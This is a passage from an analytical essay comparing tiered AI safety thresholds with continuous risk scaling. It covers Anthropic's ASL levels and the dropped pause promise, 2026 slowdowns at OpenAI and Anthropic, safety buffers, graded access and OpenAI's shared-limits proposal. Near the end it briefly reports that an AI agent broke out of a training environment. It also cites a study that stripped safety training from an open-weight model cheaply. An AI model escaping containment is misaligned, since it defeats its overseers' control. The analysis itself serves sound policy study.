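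The six extra units under the shared level provide some insurance against a wrong rating. Suppose the tests missed something and the model is really at level 3 for automated research, which calls for filters at 1, security at 2 and monitoring at 3. Under the shared level, monitoring is already at 3. Under fully separate requirements, it is at 1, and the developer doesn't know that it should be higher. Two of the six extra units are therefore useful in this case. The other four, three on filters and one on security, are still unnecessary for this model.

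Filters are the easiest safeguard to set separately for each danger, since a biology filter does nothing about malware. Security is the hardest. Anyone who steals a model gets all of its capabilities, so security has to be strong enough for the one that would be most dangerous if stolen. How much a developer should strengthen the other safeguards as a precaution depends on how far it trusts its tests. If its tests for automated research are poor, strong monitoring would be sensible even when the model is rated low for that capability.

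Anthropic's policy of July 2026 comes close to the third rule, and it treats insiders very differently depending on the danger. For non-novel weapons, it recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. For automated research, it recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Most of the people whom ASL-3 security left out in 2025 would fall under the second recommendation, which Anthropic has not committed to following unilaterally.

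## Are tiers better at holding a company to its word?

The strongest argument for tiers is that they let a company promise in advance to add certain safeguards, or stop, if a model gains a certain ability. Staff then know what the next launch will need, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it said. Rivals can adopt the same threshold, and legislators can write it into law.

A developer can ease a smooth rule a little at a time. Suppose it raises its limit on residual risk by 10% every three months, each time for a plausible reason. After eight increases it accepts 2.1 times as much risk, though no single increase was large enough to attract much attention. It could get the same result by making its estimates of each model's danger slightly more optimistic. With tiers, however, a company usually has to rewrite a published sentence to relax its protections. Critics could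 attack Anthropic's insider amendment because they had both the old wording and the new.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, that settles in advance what people may do. Or they can write a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, and leave a court to decide afterwards what was unreasonable. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that this difference in timing is the essential one.

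Rules take more effort to write, and standards take more effort to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to work it out. A rule takes less effort overall when the same situation comes up often, while a standard takes less when situations are rare or vary so much that most of a detailed rule would never apply. Kaplow also argued that people are likely to follow a rule more closely, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

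Suppose a rule for one kind of danger costs 100 units to write and 2 units per decision, while a standard costs 10 units to write and 20 per decision. After n decisions, the rule has cost 100 + 2n units and the standard 10 + 20n. The totals are equal after five decisions, and the rule is cheaper after that.

Anthropic releases several models a year that need protection against the same known biological weapons, so a detailed rule for that danger should soon be worth the effort of writing it. A rule for an ability that no model has yet might go out of date before anyone uses it. Anthropic's current policy roughly fits this pattern, since it keeps the ASL-3 safeguards for known weapons and recommends a "strong argument" for greater dangers. Karnofsky similarly thinks lists of safeguards make sense when people understand fairly well what should be on them. For more advanced abilities, he would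 recommend something closer to drug approval, in which the developer has to make the case that its product is safe.

Both tiers and continuous scaling can involve rules or standards in Kaplow's sense. The formula e ≥ 1 − T/R would be a rule if a company published its tolerance T and an exact method for estimating R. Anthropic's weapons threshold defines a tier but is partly a standard, because someone has to decide what "significantly assist" means. Continuous scaling leaves more to judgement mainly because nobody can measure R well. Better measurement would remove much of tiers' advantage here, though a few named levels would still be easier to remember and explain.

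### ASL-3 as a forcing function

A promise can change how a company works even if outsiders never check it. A forcing function is a commitment that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. Anthropic wanted its policy to be a forcing function, and in February 2026 it cited the filters it had built to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard as a success.

According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to fit the filters into the live service and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

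The policy gave the teams a shared goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed. Anthropic also had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who met regularly with the departments involved and took part in decisions that could weaken the protection. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, only some teams would have prioritized preventing jailbreaks, and protection would have been weak because it depends on many teams doing their part.

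The security standard also led Anthropic to hire more security staff and put a great deal of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, despite his doubts about concentrating on model weights.

A written account of the safeguards helped keep them in place. Karnofsky recalls that when staff discussed changing the filters or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the ASL-3 report. This is some evidence that a published standard can discourage the gradual easing described above, but a company with a smooth rule could publish the same kind of report.

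Karnofsky's account is the best evidence available, but it comes from one person who worked on the policy, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy. He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few subjects was worth the effort. Still, he was arguing for a looser policy at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the old one had achieved.

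### Why ASL-4 did not have the same effect

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years models would reach the abilities that called for ASL-4. He thought meeting the standard in that time would require a long pause or something almost as drastic, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Karnofsky describes the ASL-4 goals as "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security step by step and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

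He concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, much as a runner may go faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. His assessment of Anthropic's goals fits this explanation:

| Goal | Was it ambitious? | Was it achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks under ASL-3 | Yes | Yes, as it turned out |
| ASL-3 security, excluding skilled insiders | Not very | Yes |
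| ASL-3 security, including skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available |
| The protections expected at ASL-4 | Yes | Not close |

The people who designed these policies started with the danger and asked what protection would make the risk low. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, assumed at the time that companies would object to anything they could not do. He also thought it useful to agree on a goal first and work out later how to reach it.

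His explanation is persuasive, but using a tier to motivate staff conflicts with using it to show the public what protections the danger requires. Staff may be well motivated by a target they can achieve, even if meeting it wouldn't make the model safe, and they may see no way to reach a target based on safety. Anthropic's current policy separates the two uses by listing the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry. It also requires regular Risk Reports, which must describe any gap between the company's protections and those recommendations.

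Continuous scaling would not have solved the ASL-4 problem. If a model's weights needed protection against the most capable states, a smooth formula would also have required security that Anthropic could not build. Continuous scaling might have produced more intermediate targets, but adding tiers could do the same.

### What rivals and lawmakers copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one. By early 2026, GovAI had counted 11 other companies with comparable frameworks. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

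In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way that safety practices spread. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters for recruiting.

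A practice needs a simple description to spread in this way, and "we add these safeguards when a model can do this" is much easier to repeat than a formula with disputed inputs. But no one has been able to test this comparison properly, because no leading company has published a fully continuous policy for others to copy.

Lawmakers also copied less than supporters of tiers had hoped. The laws mostly require developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, a tier whose safeguards a company has built, such as ASL-3, is more likely to become law than one whose safeguards nobody has built.

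Companies can also copy one another in backing away from commitments. GovAI worries that others will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new public reports it introduced.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. According to GovAI, it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

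The old promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the next version, and said that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Many critics on the forum LessWrong thought Anthropic had broken its word. One recalled hearing from Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy firmly bound the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to stop, and said people had made career decisions based on that promise. Critics also pointed out that the old policy's escape clause applied when a rival reached a threshold first, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to cross one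 first.

A more basic objection was that the policy had never really bound anyone. If a company's leaders can rewrite a promise whenever they think keeping it would be a mistake, whether the company pauses depends on their opinion at the time. Some critics also rejected Anthropic's complaint that its thresholds had failed to create agreement about the danger, arguing that the company had done too little to raise the alarm as its models approached those thresholds.

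Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. He replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies. He had wanted them to speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and he pointed out that the original proposals included escape clauses. He also thought people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal, and he asked critics for more specific examples of who had promised what.

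He argues against a pause because he believes some developers close behind Anthropic would use it to catch up. He also expected that a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist instead of persuading governments to act, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. He thinks it could be right for Anthropic to stop alone in the future, but that nobody can yet describe the conditions well enough to commit to them.

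The critics have the better argument about the promise. Anthropic's description sounded like a commitment to stop, the escape clause was in a footnote, and GovAI agrees that the company failed to correct that impression. It is much harder to judge whether keeping the promise would have made anyone safer, because that depends on how rivals and governments would have responded. One of the strongest critics of the change still praised Anthropic for announcing it openly before a model made it necessary.

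GovAI's researchers preferred an honest change to an empty promise, but thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking the old promise would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and that keeping it by pausing would have sent a credible warning. A report admitting that the risk is too high would have less effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. The researchers were less worried than some critics because they had already doubted that the company would pause. They also suggested some promises that Anthropic could have added without much burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement for the board to approve the release of very capable models.

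Tiers made this retreat easy to see, and they seem to have slowed it down. The change took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it. But during that same year, the insider amendment took only an edit to a footnote. A company may therefore find it easier to weaken the details of a tier than to abandon the tier.

### Two slowdowns in 2026

Karnofsky also predicted in February 2026 that no leading AI company would slow its work significantly and unilaterally because of this kind of policy. Two companies slowed down later that year, but only one because of a tier.

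OpenAI slowed Astra in August, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data.

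| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Possible Critical ability in Astra, and the separate break-in at Hugging Face | A decision to require better security and alignment for the next generation of models |
| Had the company published the condition? | Yes, the Critical threshold | No |
| What it held back | Astra work that fell short of new controls, and some reinforcement learning | Pretraining of the next model |
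| Length | Two weeks for some training; four weeks from the announcement to Astra's release | At least six weeks, until January |

The OpenAI case gives tiers some support. OpenAI published its Critical threshold long before it had a model that might meet it, and the threshold later affected its work. Because the text was public, outsiders could also ask whether OpenAI had done enough. The framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could fairly answer that it had not yet rated Astra Critical and that the new controls were the safeguards it needed to specify.

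Karnofsky's prediction looks too strong, but this case does not clearly refute it. The threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown, and OpenAI might have stopped some of this work after the Hugging Face break-in even without a Critical level. People can also disagree about whether a few weeks is significant.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down without a tier that requires it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Earlier that month, Anthropic had declared that its automated-research threshold was met, but its policy did not require a pause at that threshold, and Amodei did not give the threshold as the reason. He called six weeks a "very substantial" delay,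 since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic applied a standard. It decided what level of safety was good enough when the question came up, without publishing a test for when it had reached that level. Amodei said the company would postpone the work further if needed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Using a standard allowed Anthropic to act before any threshold required it to, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the company will end the delay too soon, or predict whether it would delay again.

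Outsiders cannot easily check how much the delay slowed Anthropic's work, either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public claim by the chief executive if it were false. A published threshold would not have settled this, because it sets when a company should slow down but gives no evidence that the company did. OpenAI's slowdown is also hard to measure from outside.

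These two cases cannot show whether tiers or judgement would slow companies down more reliably, partly because the companies were in different situations. OpenAI was dealing with a recent break-in, while Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay calling for new laws, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The public also doesn't see the occasions when a company considered slowing down and decided against it. Mowshowitz makes the related point that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and at other times has little choice.

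Amodei announced a more rule-like measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Someone with access to the company's records could quite easily check whether it waited the full 14 days. The trigger is less exact, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

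## Can tiers and continuous scaling be combined?

A developer can combine tiers with continuous scaling by keeping a few fixed thresholds and making its response around each one more gradual. Most published policies already do some of this. The developer can act before a model reaches a threshold, test more as a model gets close, strengthen safeguards in stages, or require more than the tier's minimum for the most dangerous models. Each change fixes a particular weakness of plain tiers, but it also makes the scheme harder to explain and gives outside checkers more to verify than whether a model crossed a threshold and got the listed safeguards.

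### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin between the level at which a developer acts and the level it believes is dangerous. It guards against test errors and against models becoming dangerous before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, and called for new tests after each fourfold increase. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6/4).

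A safety margin defined in compute is hard to apply because tests produce scores. To find the score a model would have with one-sixth of the compute that makes it dangerous, staff have to know how fast scores rise as compute grows. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80, and staff expect sixfold growth in compute to add 10 points, so they set the trigger at 70. A model that scores 69 passes. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of compute, fourfold growth should take it to about 77, which is still safe. But if sixfold growth adds 30 points, the same fourfold growth will take the model to about 92 before anyone tests it again.

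Anthropic could not make such predictions with confidence, and in the policy's first year it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but Anthropic warned that it might need numerical predictions later. When Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, it asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test performance, though it still hoped to set a precise buffer.

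A buffer based on past progress can quickly go out of date, as later data from OpenAI show. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A buffer of 0.05 would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last less than four months at the new one.

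A buffer also has to cover the time a developer needs to respond. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares late action to braking near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. A simple formula includes both kinds of delay:

buffer = margin for test error + monthly growth × (months between tests + months to add safeguards)

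Suppose the margin for error is 2 units on the R scale, models gain half a unit a month, tests take place every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. The buffer is then 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 units. With the line at R = 8, the developer would have to start work on the upper tier's safeguards at 2.5, so few models would be left in the lower tier. If growth doubled, the buffer would be 9 units, more than the distance from zero to the line. Building the safeguards in advance would cut the original buffer to 3.5 units.

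Even a well-chosen buffer leaves an abrupt jump in protections, just at a lower score. It also requires an auditor to check a growth forecast in addition to a test result, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the forecast is harder to check.

### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is set below the one that triggers the full safeguards. Crossing it triggers only more testing or preparation, so a false alarm is much less burdensome.

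In the earlier example, a developer that added the stronger safeguards to every model scoring 6 or more would add them to a model at 7 about 84% of the time. Suppose instead that a score of 6 or more triggers 16 further tests, and the developer adds the safeguards only if those tests average at least 7.5. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the model at 7 gets the stronger safeguards only about 2% of the time. A model at 9 still misses them only about 0.1% of the time.

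But the extra tests cannot strengthen the lower tier's safeguards. The model at 7 is now almost certain to get them, as intended, but its residual risk is 3.5, above the tolerance of 1.

Developers can also use an early warning to start building safeguards. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it activated the standard. The plans described four layers of protection for users' access to the model and a long list of security controls, many of which the company was already using to strengthen ASL-2. A threshold can also warn of a different danger. When Anthropic added its AI research threshold, also in October 2024, it suggested that a model able to speed up AI development might be an early sign of models that could automate research in other fields.

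Preparation is hard to check. An auditor can see whether a filter is running, but a company that has promised to "accelerate" its preparations can go a long time without finishing anything and still truthfully say it is keeping its promise.

### Phasing safeguards in across a band

A developer can make the jump in safeguards between tiers smaller by strengthening protections gradually as models approach the next threshold. Buffers and early warnings do not change the size of that jump.

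Take the two-tier scheme from earlier, with safeguards that stop 50% of the harm below R = 8 and 93.75% above it. Suppose the developer keeps the line at 8 but starts to raise protection at R = 4. Between those points, the share of harm that the safeguards stop rises in a straight line:

e = 50% + (R − 4) × 10.94 percentage points

| R | Share stopped, plain tiers | Share stopped, phased in | Residual risk, plain tiers | Residual risk, phased in |
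|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 60.9% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 50% | 71.9% | 3.00 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 50% | 82.8% | 3.50 | 1.20 |
| 7.9 | 50% | 92.7% | 3.95 | 0.58 |
| 8.1 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The highest residual risk below the line falls from almost 4 to about 2, and the cliff at 8 disappears. Test errors also do less damage, because a model that scores just under 8 gets nearly the same safeguards as one that scores just over. For the model at 9, whose test has a standard deviation of one unit, the average residual risk falls from 1.19 to 0.64, which is within the tolerance.

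Models between 2 and about 7.3 still exceed the tolerance. Starting the rise at 2 instead of 4 would lower the peak to about 1.4. To bring every model within the tolerance, the developer would have to follow the curve 1 − T/R up to the line, which is continuous scaling for every model below 8.

Phasing in requires stronger filters for models with R between 4 and 8, which use more computing power and turn away more honest users. It also works only for safeguards that the developer can adjust. Suppose a quarter of the harm would come through stolen weights, and weight security stays at the lower standard until R reaches 8. The residual risk at R = 7.9 is then 1.42 instead of 0.58, so part of the cliff remains. Installing the stronger security at R = 4 would remove the rest of the cliff, but the developer would have to pay for that security much sooner.

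Developers' incentives also change, because the jump in requirements at 8 becomes a gradual increase across the band. A developer gains little by stopping just short of 8, but it can slightly reduce its requirements by understating its score anywhere in the band.

An auditor would struggle to confirm that the safeguards on a model at 6 stop 71.9% of the harm and not 60.9%, because red-teaming is not nearly precise enough. The auditor could check that the filters have the agreed settings, but would have to trust the developer's estimate of how much harm those settings prevent.

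### A precedent from US banking

US bank regulation moved from one large step to several smaller ones in 2018 and 2019. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act had applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 regulators sorted large banks into four categories and set requirements that rose with size and other signs of risk.

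The liquidity rule shows how the new steps worked. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Banks in the two strictest categories had to meet it in full, and those in the next category had to meet at least 85% of it. Banks in the lowest category had to meet either 70% of it or none, depending on how much short-term funding they raised from financial markets.

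Silicon Valley Bank was in the lowest category and used little of that funding, so the liquidity rule did not apply to it. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published the following month, put much of the blame on the bank's managers. But it also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder for supervisors to act. It estimated that under the old liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The bank's first supervisory stress test, a check on whether it could survive a severe recession, was not due until 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

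One failure isn't enough evidence that graded rules are worse than a single threshold, partly because the reform also weakened the rules for mid-sized banks. The worked example instead adds protection below the threshold and removes none above it. A company that claims to be smoothing a threshold could be adding protections or weakening them, so critics should check where the graded protections begin relative to the old threshold.

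The case also shows two ways a graded rule can fail. First, how much of the liquidity rule applied to a bank depended on its short-term market funding, which did not capture the main danger, that depositors with large uninsured balances could all withdraw their money at once. Second, requirements that take effect after a fixed delay can come too late for an institution that grows quickly. AI models improve much faster than banks grow, so a developer should phase in safeguards as a model's capabilities increase rather than on a fixed schedule.

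### Tier minimums with a risk target above them

A tier's safeguards can also serve as a floor. The developer then has to meet both the tier's fixed minimum and a limit on residual risk, so the requirement is whichever of the two is stricter:

e ≥ max(floor, 1 − T/R)

The floor protects against underestimates of risk. Suppose capability tests place a model in the upper tier and its true R is 16, but the developer estimates 4. A risk target alone would require safeguards that stop 75% of the harm, leaving a residual risk of 4, while the floor of 93.75% would leave 1. The target protects against a tier that is too wide. For a model with an R of 40, the floor alone would leave a residual risk of 2.5, so the target raises the requirement to 97.5%. The combination is useful only if the capability tests and the risk estimate don't contain the same error.

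The Frontier Model Forum describes two checks that have roughly this form, a capability threshold followed by a judgement of residual risk. Its member companies measure that risk against different baselines. With a fixed baseline, a developer asks how much riskier the world is with its new model than it was at a set date, such as 2023. With a marginal baseline, it asks how much risk the model adds to that from everything already available, including rivals' models.

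The Frontier Model Forum warns that a marginal baseline can lead to "risk creep". If ten models each add 0.9 to the risk, each one stays under a limit of 1, but together they add 9. A fixed baseline avoids this but can force a careful company to withhold help that people can easily get elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's danger before safeguards, while Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools did not already allow. Under its policy, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protection. It had to confirm that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

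Anthropic's current policy uses its existing ASL-3 protections as a floor and relies on judgement rather than a number above that floor. Anthropic sets out this judgement in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where Anthropic contributes little to them. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must approve the report. These steps make risk creep easier to notice, but without a stated tolerance, outsiders can check the floor much more easily than the judgement.

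### Wider access for vetted users

Strong safeguards also block honest users, including the researchers and defenders who would benefit most from a capable model. A developer can reduce this burden by giving people more access as it learns more about them, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Under its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be if the partner wanted different safeguards. The company described vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that it replaces some of the protection the filters would have given.

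Suppose a model has an R of 16 and its filters stop 93.75% of the harm, which leaves 1. One customer in twenty applies for unfiltered access, and without filters or vetting this group would cause a twentieth of the harm, or 0.8. If vetting keeps out 95% of the attackers, the group causes 0.04. The other customers cause 0.95, so the total is 0.99. If vetting keeps out only 80%, the group causes 0.16 and the total rises to 1.11, above the tolerance of 1. Vetting therefore has to work about as well as the filters it replaces. In practice it may have to work better, because attackers have more reason to apply than other customers do.

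*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 proposal by Toh and Jain, would apply graded access to every AI system. It has three tiers:

- **AI for Learning.** Developers deliberately limit what these systems can do. Anyone can use them anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
- **AI for Exploration.** Researchers and businesses get more capable systems. Registration, identity checks and monitoring become stricter as capability rises within the tier.
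- **Full-Scale Frontier AI.** Only vetted organisations get access, for approved purposes. The provider logs their use and can cut them off, and nobody publishes the weights.

The design has discrete tiers, but protections increase gradually within the middle one. Assessors would score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field where it is used, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score sets the tier. If a developer has not yet shown that a system is safe, the system can go provisionally into the next tier up, which gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

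Using the highest result is cautious, but it brings back the main fault of bundling. A system for operational use in aviation or finance would automatically need frontier-level access controls, even if it could do very little else. The scheme is also demanding to run, because a checker has to know who each user is as well as the system's tier.

Graded access depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Once a developer publishes them, it can't give a vetted hospital more access than an anonymous user. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

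### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If only one developer adopts any of these designs, it may still lose ground to its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for limits that all leading AI companies would share.

Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, when an AI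 agent broke out of a training environment, the company paused training and evaluation of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

One gauge of progress towards each threshold would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki believes that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict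 a very large body of data.

OpenAI would be combining a continuous measure, perplexity, with stepped limits. Mowshowitz (2026) points out serious gaps in this measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It covers only pretraining, and much of the recent progress in AI came from later stages. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces. OpenAI measured its models on text from its private codebase.

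Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for following one company's progress and wants other developers to publish theirs. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests. These would cover some of what the measure misses, but would also give companies more results to dispute.

Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which would require evidence before each step. But the proposal cannot stop any company until someone sets the first limit and decides who will check compliance.

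The evidence may also be a problem. Westover criticised a similar proposal, under which a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He doubts that anyone yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let companies continue, and their approval could become a formality.

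Anthropic already has a conditional version of a shared limit. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their level of protection and to delay its own work until it does. It also promises to delay as needed if it is clearly in the lead. Both promises apply to models that cross its automated-research threshold, which it declared met in November, so they may already matter. But Anthropic expects to often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition holds. Published perplexity scores would help it judge how capable rivals' models are, but not how well they are protected.
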